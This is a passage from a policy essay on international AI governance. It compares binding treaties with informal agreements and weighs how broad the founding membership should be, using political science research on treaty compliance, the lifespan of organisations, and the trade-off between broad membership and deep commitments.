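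The two-thirds rule is therefore less of an obstacle to a binding AI agreement than it first appears. A president could probably agree alone to exchange incident reports that the government already holds. Congress would have to act if the agreement needed much money or gave inspectors new powers over American companies, but an ordinary law would be enough.

Once a treaty is in force, amending it can take longer than ratifying it. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to enlarge its governing board. The amendment needed ratification by two thirds of them, and a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it. An AI treaty that fixed a computing threshold in its main text could be similarly hard to update, while developers found ways to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

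Negotiators can reduce this problem by putting technical details in an annex that members can change more easily than the treaty itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used this route in November 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect the following June. This works well for changing a list or a number, but less well for changing who has a vote or what inspectors may see.

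Delegating work to a permanent staff also carries a risk, because the staff may acquire interests that the organisation's members do not share. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes organisational theory according to which international officials seek larger budgets and new tasks even after their original work is finished. Some founders of an AI body might welcome officials independent enough to judge, for instance, a dispute between the United States and China, but those two governments are the least likely to want them.

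### The case for informality

Lipson argues that informal agreements are useful because their status is more ambiguous than a treaty's. Governments can reach them quickly and quietly, avoid ratification, and change or abandon them later with less embarrassment. Informal promises can still be as important as formal ones. Lipson's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the United States and the Soviet Union ended informally. The bargain included a private American assurance about removing missiles from Turkey, which President Kennedy could hardly have submitted to the Senate.

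*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) also makes an economic argument for soft law, as one of four explanations for its use. A state that breaks a binding rule loses reputation, but its partners do not gain what it loses, as they would if it paid them a fine. If some violations are likely even between well-meaning states, a binding rule can therefore leave the group worse off overall. States should accept that loss only if the binding rule prevents enough violations to make up for it. The argument partly fits AI, because governments do not yet know which safety rules they will be able to follow.

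In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2014) proposed that states use informal bodies instead of formal ones when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or want weaker enforcement. Their later dataset includes 149 informal bodies that states have created since 1815. In each, senior representatives of at least three states meet repeatedly on the basis of shared expectations, without a treaty or a permanent secretariat.

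Both formal and informal bodies were rare in the nineteenth century. The number of formal bodies rose steeply after the Second World War and levelled off in the 1990s, while informal ones began to multiply in the 1980s and were still increasing when the data ended. By 2017, 94 of the 149 informal bodies were still purely informal, 36 had become more formal, usually by adding a secretariat, and 19 had ceased to exist. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data include 343 formal organisations that still existed in 2015, so on this narrow definition formal bodies outnumbered informal ones by more than three to one.

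*The New Terrain of Global Governance* uses a looser definition, counting every organisation with a non-binding founding instrument as informal. It finds that informal organisations make up a third of all those operating and are similar in size to formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal, by contrast, report an average of 24 members for informal bodies and 37 for formal ones. The common belief that informal bodies are small may therefore depend on which ones researchers count.

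Vabulas and Snidal classify 32% of informal bodies as dealing with security, compared with 4% of formal organisations. They suggest this is because governments are especially reluctant to give up control over security, and because informal meetings leave fewer records and make it easier to keep secrets. Both reasons apply to advanced AI, where governments might want to discuss a dangerous capability without revealing publicly how to reproduce it.

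Informal bodies can also have precise rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no treaty, but its 35 members follow a common export policy for a detailed list of equipment, software and technology. It would be an obvious model for controls on AI chips. But each government decides on its own exports, so members don't have to let foreign inspectors into their factories.

These figures are better evidence of what governments prefer than of what works. Informal bodies also attract governments that want to do very little, and Vabulas and Snidal do not measure whether members behave differently after joining.

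### Does a binding agreement change behaviour?

States may sign treaties only where they expect to comply anyway, so simply comparing compliance with binding and non-binding agreements would be misleading. Political scientists have argued about this since the early 2000s, often using the International Monetary Fund as an example. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had accepted a legal duty not to restrict payments for ordinary trade were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference came from which countries had accepted the duty, rather than from the duty itself. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that accepted the duty with countries that had been similar beforehand but did not accept it, and still found an effect.

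Screening might be useful for AI even if a treaty changed nobody's behaviour directly. In the racing model of Fudenberg and Koh, a developer may race only because it expects its rival to race. A treaty that only sincere governments were willing to ratify could change that expectation. It would not restrain a government that stayed out.

The most direct comparison of legal forms is *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019), which studied 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements on water quality in European rivers that flow from one country into another. Cooperation is hard in this setting because an upstream country has little selfish reason to pay for cleaner water downstream. The full dataset covers 39 rivers and 43 pairs of countries, and the main analysis uses about 570 yearly observations from 1990 to 2007.

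The analysis covers organic pollution, mostly from sewage and industry, at stations within five kilometres of a border. It compares changes on rivers with an agreement to changes over the same years on rivers without one. It controls for water flow, temperature, population, income, trade, democracy and membership of the European Union.

Binding agreements were associated with cleaner water. Organic pollution was an estimated quarter lower than without an agreement when all the controls were included, and about 17% lower with controls only for flow, temperature and population. The estimate for non-binding agreements was close to zero in both cases. The estimated reduction was largest for binding agreements that were also precise and provided for monitoring and dispute settlement.

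Comparing each river with itself over time removes permanent differences between rivers, but it does not fully solve the selection problem. If a government starts to care more about pollution, then builds treatment plants and signs a treaty in the same few years, the method would count at least some of the improvement as an effect of the treaty. There were also only nine non-binding agreements, and few were left by the end of the period. The Danube was the only river basin that began with a non-binding agreement, so all the evidence on starting informally comes from it. The benefit of binding agreements remained when the Danube was left out.

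Köppel and Sprinz acknowledge that earlier research was divided. One project by Breitmeier, Young and Zürn found that more legalised institutions were more effective. Another by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young found that compliance was at best slightly higher when rules were binding, and that non-binding agreements were better at solving the underlying problem. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff also concluded that soft law had done more to change behaviour. This may be because governments promise more when they are not bound, so they can miss their targets and still achieve more than a cautious treaty would have required.

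On balance, some evidence suggests that making an agreement legally binding helps, particularly with precise rules and monitoring. The size of the effect for AI is unknown. It is much harder to tell from abroad what a laboratory is training than to detect river pollution, which a downstream country can test for on its own side of the border.

### Which organisations die?

A treaty does not guarantee that an organisation will last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tracked 561 formal organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them ended within ten years of founding.

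Vabulas and Snidal report a death rate of 13% for informal bodies, compared with 34% for formal ones in an older dataset. They rightly warn that informal bodies are younger and have had less time to fail. They also acknowledge that their search may have favoured better-established bodies, and short-lived clubs would be easy to miss.

The two rates also use different definitions of death. The 13% counts only informal bodies that ended without a replacement, while the formal rate includes organisations that were replaced or absorbed. These made up 101 of the 218 deaths in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's newer data, and excluding them lowers the formal rate to about 20%. The remaining gap could easily come from differences in age and record-keeping, so the data give no good reason to think that either form is more durable.

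Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical analysis is more useful for comparing formal organisations with one another. At any given age, each additional member is associated with about a 3% lower risk of death. The causation may run the other way, since successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. The First World War provides a partial check because the organisations did not cause its outbreak. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, the survivors had an average of 14 members, compared with 7 for those that died. Only 2 of the 19 technical organisations died, but both security organisations did.

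*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020), a follow-up study, found that international shocks such as wars are a leading immediate cause of organisations' deaths. Organisations were most vulnerable if they were new, had few members or lacked central structures. Security organisations were also more than twice as likely to die as technical ones. A small new body for limiting military uses of AI would have nearly all of these weaknesses. A body that set testing standards would be more likely to survive, especially if it had a proper secretariat. But both studies cover only formal organisations, so they cannot show whether a treaty would have saved an informal club.

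### Are treaties too slow for AI?

The most common objection to an AI treaty is that it would be out of date before it took effect. Past treaties give mixed support for this:

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 |
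| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force |

The Early Notification Convention is the most encouraging case. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and six months later a treaty was in force that required governments to tell others about nuclear accidents that might affect them. The shock of the accident helped negotiators, but so did the existing IAEA and the voluntary guidelines it had published on the subject the year before. An AI body that had already agreed on an informal reporting format could likewise move quickly after an accident.

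The US Senate can approve a treaty quickly. It consented to the Partial Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after the signing. The treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect, and it banned tests only where other countries could detect them without entering the tester's territory. Earlier talks had stalled over on-site inspection, and the three governments reached agreement quickly by leaving out underground tests.

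The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests and provides for inspections, but it has not taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and several other states on the list have not ratified it either. If the founders of an AI treaty require every country with an advanced chip industry to ratify, any one of those countries could block it. They could require fewer ratifications, but then the treaty might enter into force without a state whose restraint the others were counting on.

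So treaties can be fast if they require little or need few parties. The INF Treaty required intrusive inspections and took effect within six months of signing, but negotiating it took six years, on and off. A delay that long would be a serious problem for AI, and a treaty's supporters cannot count on an accident to shorten it. An informal agreement would not necessarily be faster, because rivals who disagree about inspections will still disagree if the document is non-binding.

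Supporters of treaties reply that a new government can quickly abandon informal promises. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment that the Obama administration never submitted to the Senate. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

New governments have withdrawn from treaties too. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking the Senate, but the treaty required six months' notice. A similar notice period could be valuable for AI because it would give the other members time to respond before a departing state was free to exceed the agreed limits, provided that state did not secretly exceed them sooner.

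Some statistical evidence bears on the question, but it compares two binding forms. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* found that agreements the United States made with the Senate's consent lasted longer than executive agreements, and attributes this to the political difficulty of obtaining that consent. Koremenos (2019) explains that an agreement "lasts" in this analysis if it stays on the State Department's yearly list of treaties in force. An agreement can drop off the list because it has achieved its purpose. Nyarko controls for several other differences, but presidents may still send the Senate the agreements they most expect to last.

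*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* uses data from 1815 to 2014 and finds that one member's exit from an organisation can be inconsequential, while several exits raise the risk that the organisation dies. When a region's dominant power leaves, the remaining members sometimes respond with reforms that strengthen the organisation. But a body that limits advanced AI could formally survive an American or Chinese withdrawal and still lose most of its purpose.

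### Incident reports and inspections

Sharing incident reports needs less from a treaty than most tasks in AI governance. Precision matters most, because members have to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and which details to include. Obligation matters less at the start, because governments want to receive warnings and others may stop sharing theirs with a government that never sends any. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 began with a memorandum that took effect on the day the two governments signed it, without a Senate vote.

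An informal agreement to report incidents is weakest when an incident would embarrass the government or reveal a secret capability. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A treaty would make such silence a breach, but other members would still have to find out about the incident. National laws that require companies to report incidents and protect employees who come forward would probably bring more incidents to light than turning the international agreement into a treaty. For incident reporting, it seems sensible to start with an informal agreement and consider a treaty later.

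Inspectors visiting a data centre might need to count chips, check how operators have connected them, or examine records of training runs. The owners will worry about trade secrets, and governments about espionage. Members would have to agree in detail on which sites are covered, how much notice inspectors give, what equipment they bring and what the host may hide from them. Someone would also have to decide what happens if a host refuses access.

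A company or government could allow all of this voluntarily, and Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies could start that way. Voluntary access is a good way to test methods but a poor basis for a limit on capabilities, because a government can withdraw its invitation just when it has something to hide, and other governments will not know whether it is cheating or only protecting ordinary secrets. If states are going to hold back their own laboratories based on what inspectors find, they have good reason to want a binding right of access, backed by domestic law.

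That does not always require an international agency. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites directly, and Abbott and colleagues rate the arms control treaties between the two countries high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The United States and China could do the same with data centres, and might trust their own experts more than an agency's. With more members this becomes impractical. If ten states all inspected one another, there would be 90 pairings of inspector and host, and few of the ten would have enough experts to take part. A shared inspectorate would suit a group of that size much better, and it would need the budget, immunities and legal powers that are hardest to obtain without a treaty.

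## How broad should the founding membership be?

Founders have two general reasons to keep their numbers low. Each additional state brings interests that negotiators must reconcile with everyone else's, and if all must agree, the least willing state limits how much the others can promise one another.

Trade talks suggest that negotiations take longer with more parties. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of numbers, because the later talks also covered services, farming and intellectual property. But Cihon and colleagues also expect AI talks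 to be slow because negotiations over a new technology tend to drag when a few states have much more at stake than the rest or know much more about it, and both are true of AI.

The 2015 Paris climate agreement illustrates the second problem. Negotiators weakened it to include the United States. They expected the Senate to reject binding targets, so they let each country set its own pledge and imposed few legal duties on anyone. The United States joined by executive action and has since left twice.

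Majority voting would remove the veto only for states that have already joined. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) points out that a state that expects to be outvoted can refuse to sign, whereas a district outvoted in a national legislature must still obey the law.

### Starting small and growing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states will usually cooperate more deeply in a large body that began small than in one that began large. The states that want the most cooperation should write the rules first and admit others as their preferences converge.

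Suppose eleven states are negotiating how many days outside evaluators must have to test a frontier model before its release. The keenest state wants 110 days, the next wants 100, and so on down to 10. Every member must follow the same rule, and a simple majority decides. If all eleven join at the start, they will settle on 60 days, the preference of the middle state, because a majority would vote against any longer or shorter period. If only the five keenest states found the body, they will settle on 90 days, the preference of the middle founder.

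The founders can then choose when to let others in. If they immediately admitted the state that wants 60 days, the rule would fall to between 80 and 90 days. If they wait until that state also wants 90 days, perhaps because it has seen the founders' companies cope with the delay, admitting it leaves the rule unchanged. Once all six latecomers have joined this way, the body has eleven members and a 90-day rule.

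This simple version is incomplete. If the six latecomers would have changed their minds anyway, a body that included them from the start could eventually have voted for 90 days too. Starting small is therefore an advantage only if it helps to change their minds or protects the founders' rule from them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that decisions need a two-thirds majority, and such a rule can provide the protection. Suppose members change the required testing period in small steps, each needing two thirds of the votes. If all eleven states were founding members and started with no required testing period, they would stop at 40 days, because a further increase needs eight votes and only seven states want one. The five keenest states on their own would reach 80 days. If the other six then joined with their preferences unchanged, the period would stay at 80 days, because only seven of the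 eleven would want to shorten it. Starting with the five keenest states therefore doubles the testing period, even though the eventual members, their preferences and the voting rule are the same.

The European Union is the best-known case that fits the theory. Six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957, partly because other West European governments were unwilling to integrate as far. The Union now has 27 members and is much more closely integrated, with most members sharing a single currency. This is some evidence for starting small, although nobody can know how a Community with twelve founders would have developed.

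Some later research also supports starting small. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups reach shallower trade agreements when they first negotiate, because their preferences differ more. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a theoretical study of climate cooperation, finds that a small coalition can grow large over time. Its model contrasts narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived with broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

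Founding an AI body with only the keenest states is awkward because those states, such as the ones behind the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, mostly have no frontier laboratories. The six founders of the European Communities, by contrast, included large economies such as France, West Germany and Italy, so their rules mattered from the start.

### What if members accept different obligations?

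In the testing example, all members follow the same rule. Gilligan argues that using a uniform rule produces the trade-off between breadth and depth, and that the trade-off disappears if an agreement can set a different obligation for each member.

Gilligan's model is easiest to picture as a treaty on pollution. Each state *i* chooses an amount of pollution *xᵢ*. It prefers to emit *zᵢ* itself and wants the other states to emit nothing. Its loss is (*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² plus the sum of the squares of the other states' pollution. Without a treaty, every state emits its preferred amount.

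A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the round fails and another proposer is chosen at random. Once all have accepted, members punish cheating by returning to their old pollution levels for a while. The proposer therefore looks for the limits that suit it best while leaving every other member just willing to sign and comply.

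Gilligan works through a case with five states, four of which prefer to emit 1 unit while the fifth, more reluctant, prefers 2:

| | Proposer | Each of the three other keen states | Reluctant state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty among the four keen states | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty among all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

Including the reluctant state leads the three keen states other than the proposer to cut more. They gain so much from the reluctant state's reduction from 2 to 1.34 that the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts in return, while slightly easing its own limit. Each state has its own limit, so including the reluctant state doesn't require weakening a common standard.

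The model's weak point is free-riding. The reluctant state's loss is 0.739 inside the treaty but only 0.549 if the other four go ahead without it, so it would rather stay out. It signs only because, in the model, a single refusal stops the treaty for everyone. Real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. The result shows that a broad agreement can be deep, but not how to get a reluctant state to join one.

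Gilligan also accepts that the trade-off remains where members need a single policy. A currency union has one money supply, and governments argued over whether a "hard core" should adopt the euro first. But the founders of several large post-war agreements seem not to have worried about breadth. GATT's early members included India, one of the world's most protectionist states, and the International Monetary Fund began with 39 members, about 89% of all market economies.

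Statistical work on environmental treaties suggests that some kinds of depth discourage membership more than others. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examines more than 200 treaties and finds that specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Provisions for assistance and for settling disputes increased participation. These results are encouraging for an AI body that needs inspections, though few environmental treaties give foreign inspectors access to anything as sensitive as a frontier laboratory.

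What a treaty requires on paper can differ from what its members do, so *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* measures depth in GATT and the WTO by how much joint membership increased trade between countries. The equivalent for AI would be how far laboratories changed their plans, which is harder to observe than trade.

### Which AI rules can differ between members?

Gilligan's result depends on every reduction helping somewhat, whoever makes it. This fairly describes some AI risks. If the danger of misuse grows with the total computing power available for a certain purpose, members could accept different national allowances. They could also contribute in different ways. The Netherlands could track sales of chip-making machines, the United States could open data centres to inspectors, and a country with neither could provide staff or money.

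Members can also use different laws to reach the same goal. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, call this "functional equivalence". They examined 327 AI policy documents published by the African Union, the G20, ASEAN and APEC between 2015 and 2024. All four prioritised the same ten themes but chose different tools. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours trials supervised by a regulator, while the African Union wants data that better represent Africans. The documents are evidence of shared aims, but they do not show that the tools work equally well. A government that hosts a laboratory could describe a weak voluntary scheme as functionally equivalent to another country's licensing law.

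A ceiling on dangerous capabilities leaves much less room for rules that differ between members. In the racing model of Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster becomes possible as soon as the leading developer crosses the safety threshold, so a treaty that let one country cross it would protect nobody. Security for a jointly owned model is similar, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. These rules have to be nearly the same for everyone with the relevant technology, so founders again face a trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments.

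Requiring every member to follow the same rule makes a broad group settle for weak commitments only when members strongly disagree about how demanding the rule should be. Members of an incident-reporting body must use the same definition of an incident, but governments can agree on one fairly easily, so the body can start with many members. A body that sets capability limits has good reason to begin with the few states whose laboratories could exceed those limits.

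### Which states are indispensable?

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members, but they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted, according to Gilligan. For an agreement of this kind, the share of the dangerous activity that members control matters more than the number of members.

AI activity is at least as concentrated. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked,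 the United States had about three quarters and China about 15%.

These figures are one to two years old, shares in this field can change fast, and each measure has its own bias. Investment probably understates China's position. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones on some benchmarks, despite China's much smaller total investment. But the same two countries lead on all three measures, by a wide margin over any third.

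Advanced chips depend on suppliers in a different set of places. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and tools. None of these places leads in frontier models, but each could make it harder for others to build them.

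Which states a body needs therefore depends on how it plans to restrain AI laboratories. If it relies on their home governments to restrain them willingly, it needs both the United States and China. If members plan to hold back an unwilling state by denying it chips, they need the states whose companies make chipmaking equipment, but not the target itself. Denial has worked only partly against China, as DeepSeek's model showed, and would be even harder to use against the United States, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and ASML's machines contain light sources made in San Diego.

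Taiwan is a special difficulty because Beijing opposes its membership of organisations for sovereign states. The WTO got round this by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" three weeks after China joined in December 2001. An AI body that included China and tracked chips from the factory onwards would need a similar arrangement, or would have to deal indirectly with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

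### Four possible founding groups

| Founding group | What it could enforce | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Limits on most frontier laboratories, with mutual inspection | Laboratories elsewhere, and models that anyone can already download |
| United States and its allies, without China | Common testing, security and export rules for American and allied companies | Chinese laboratories and their customers |
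| Middle powers, without the United States or China | Conditions for selling AI in their own markets, and some equipment controls | Training and internal use of models in the two leading countries |
| All UN members | Little without the consent of the leading states | Nobody on paper, but perhaps the most dangerous activities in practice |

An agreement between only the United States and China would involve the fewest parties but the hardest negotiation. Kerry and colleagues describe the two countries' cooperation on AI as tentative and narrow, with the most concrete work aimed at avoiding unintended conflict from autonomous weapons. Even so, they argue that limits on military AI must begin with these two countries, because no broader consensus is possible until they agree. The same reasoning applies to a ceiling on capabilities. Laboratories in other countries would be a smaller problem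 at first, since both governments could restrict chip exports and forbid their own companies to move training abroad. That problem would grow as other countries caught up, so the agreement would eventually need new members.

A group of American allies would have more similar interests, and Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded states. The allies could share classified warnings, agree on security standards for laboratories and build models together, all of which would be useful whether or not China takes part. But if they also slowed their own laboratories, their lead would shrink each month. They could delay briefly for safety work without losing their lead, but how long would depend on how far ahead they were and how quickly Chinese developers were advancing. The American government, which opposes new governing institutions, would also have to support a rule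 requiring the slowdown.

Middle powers have more influence over products than over research. A jurisdiction with a large market can require tests of any model sold there, as the European Union does, and most companies would rather comply than leave. Such rules give the group no control over a model that a laboratory uses only internally, perhaps to speed up research. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could add pressure by restricting equipment, but all three joined the American supply-chain group and would risk a serious dispute with Washington.

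The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge is more optimistic about what such countries can do. It argues that AI depends on a complex production system that no superpower can control alone, and expects a future of small groups of states. Another Bennett School article (2026) adds that countries gain influence by hosting the talks in which rules take shape, and gives the example of ASEAN, which works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives without adopting any of them. The changing agendas of the AI summits support the point about hosting and also show its limits, because a host can put a subject on the agenda but cannot make a laboratory's home government act on it.

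The UN General Assembly could adopt rules by majority vote over the objections of the United States or China, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but both countries can veto them. Including every state from the start therefore doesn't remove the need to persuade these two. Universal membership does suit tasks that need as many participants as possible, such as setting a common format for incident reports or running a programme to widen access to AI.

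### Who should have a say?

The argument for broad membership is partly about fairness. An AI disaster could harm people in countries with no frontier laboratory, and so could rules that delayed their access to useful systems. António Guterres argued for breadth at WAICO's launch in July 2026, saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he also said a handful of countries or companies cannot govern the technology.

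A narrow founding group may also misjudge what other countries need. Kerry and colleagues observe that some countries with advanced AI worry about existential risk, while most countries with little AI see failing to adopt it as the existential risk. If all the founders came from the first group, they might choose a ceiling that they considered cautious but everyone else saw as a way for the founders to keep their lead.

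Supporters of broad membership also predict that states will resist rules they had no part in writing. India, for example, has always refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The African Union already claims a right to help design global AI rules, according to the Bennett School. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, warns that competing American, Chinese and UN-led models push countries with limited capacity to align with a bloc instead of shaping their own future.

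Defenders of a small founding group reply that people in excluded countries also have an interest in rules that work. A universal body that spent five years agreeing on a statement would give them a voice but little protection. A broad body can also leave most decisions to a few states. The International Monetary Fund has 191 members, but a board of 25 directors, most of whom represent several countries each, runs its daily business. States can also have influence without membership, since a small group could consult outsiders before offering them votes.

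The weight the fairness argument deserves seems to depend on what the founders intend to do. If the United States and China agreed only to restrain their own laboratories, other countries would receive some benefits later but would also be safer, and the restrained companies would bear much of the remaining burden. If the founders also denied chips to non-members, they would burden countries that had never agreed to it, and those countries would have a much stronger claim to take part from the start. For verification, the strength of outsiders' claim falls somewhere in between, since they would want to know whether the limits were real but would not necessarily need to run the inspections.

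### Do narrow groups create rivals?

A further objection is that excluded states will set up their own institution. Political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane use the term "competitive regime creation" for cases where dissatisfied states set up a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. Guey and colleagues apply the idea to WAICO, which they see as well placed to compete with Western clubs because it has no values test for entry.

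Cihon and colleagues examine the wider choice between one central body and many overlapping ones, and they identify several problems with fragmentation. Separate bodies may adopt contradictory policies. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase those down until 2016. Poorer states and civil society groups also struggle to attend meetings in many places.

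Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give it the answer it wants. Powerful states do this most successfully. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to its intellectual property organisation and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.

But Cihon and colleagues also find advantages in having several bodies. A state that rejects a comprehensive treaty may accept one part of it, and if one body fails, the others can survive. Separate arrangements can also merge, as GATT and other trade agreements did into the WTO, although that took decades. They warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In their longer article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), they apply the same reasoning to AI that can do every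 task better and more cheaply than people, and still expect fragmentation to continue for now.

Later writers worry less about fragmentation. The Carnegie Endowment considers some of it inevitable, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* argues for embracing it. Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. The comparison suits research and technical standards, where two groups studying the same problem may learn more than one would, but it fits a ceiling on capabilities poorly. If two bodies set different limits, developers and their governments have a reason to prefer the more lenient one, and the stricter limit loses much of its value.

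The claim that Western clubs provoked Chinese ones can be checked, at least roughly, against the dates:

| Date | Initiative | Led by | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI principles | Advanced economies | Outside the OECD, but endorsed G20 principles based on them |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI | Advanced economies | Outside |
| May 2023 | Hiroshima process | G7 | Outside |
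| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Founder |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Britain | Signed the declaration |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | United States | Outside |
| July 2025 | Proposal for WAICO | China | Founder |
| August 2025 | UN panel and Global Dialogue | United Nations | Member |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica | United States | Outside |
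| July 2026 | WAICO agreement | China | Founder |

The order of events broadly fits the charge. Western governments had founded two AI clubs without China before Beijing launched its own initiative, and they founded another before Beijing proposed WAICO. Li Qiang also expressed a grievance when he introduced the organisation in 2025. He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, and contrasted the proposal with an AI industry dominated by a few Western companies.

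That complaint is more about who controls the technology than about who belongs to the Global Partnership. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, a year before China's first initiative, and those controls harmed Chinese companies far more than exclusion from a voluntary club did. Guey and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that China had long wanted to make rules for AI instead of following other countries'. Beijing might have founded its own organisation even if every Western body had invited it to join.

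The cases where China had a seat also count against a simple version of the theory. China signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks after launching its own initiative, but did not sign the declaration at the next summit in Seoul. In 2024, China and the United States supported each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. China gained full membership of the new UN bodies in August 2025 and still went ahead with WAICO eleven months later. UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, and did not treat it as an attack on the UN.

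The United States may also have been responding to China when it launched Pax Silica five months after the WAICO proposal, though competition over chips and minerals would probably have led to some such group anyway. Western governments have also split among themselves. When Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it in the G7, and its supporters took the idea to the OECD. The Global Partnership, one of the clubs that supposedly provoked China, grew out of that forum shopping among allies.

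Being excluded from a club may matter more to the countries that join a rival organisation than to the country that leads it. Seven more states, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Georgia, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). Most of the seven had no place in the older clubs, so WAICO's promise of access to AI had obvious appeal. A Western-led body that offered something similar could probably have kept many of them interested. Countries can still belong to both sides' organisations, as Brazil and Serbia do.

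For now the two sets of bodies mostly do different work. Guey and colleagues think WAICO's design best suits a forum where developing countries prepare common positions to take elsewhere, and is less suited to setting rival rules. Such a forum would do little harm to a separate agreement on capability limits. The danger would be greater if an American-led group set a limit without China and WAICO then adopted a looser one, because Chinese laboratories could exceed the American limit and still claim to follow international rules.

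## When do outsiders join, and when do members let them in?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expect latecomers to join a small body once they want the same rules as its founders. But free-riding can still stop the body from growing, because a state that agrees with every rule may prefer to benefit without joining.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study agreements that no outside authority can enforce. In one, states settle the membership and terms together, while outsiders choose their own response. In the other, states deal with one another repeatedly and can renegotiate. Both models suggest that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource they want to protect.

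### Why a club of four does not become ten

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, sets out a simple model. In an example with ten identical states, each state either contributes or does not. For AI, contributing might mean keeping laboratories below an agreed ceiling. Each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 1, but the contributor loses 3.5. No state would contribute alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten contributed, each would gain a net 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

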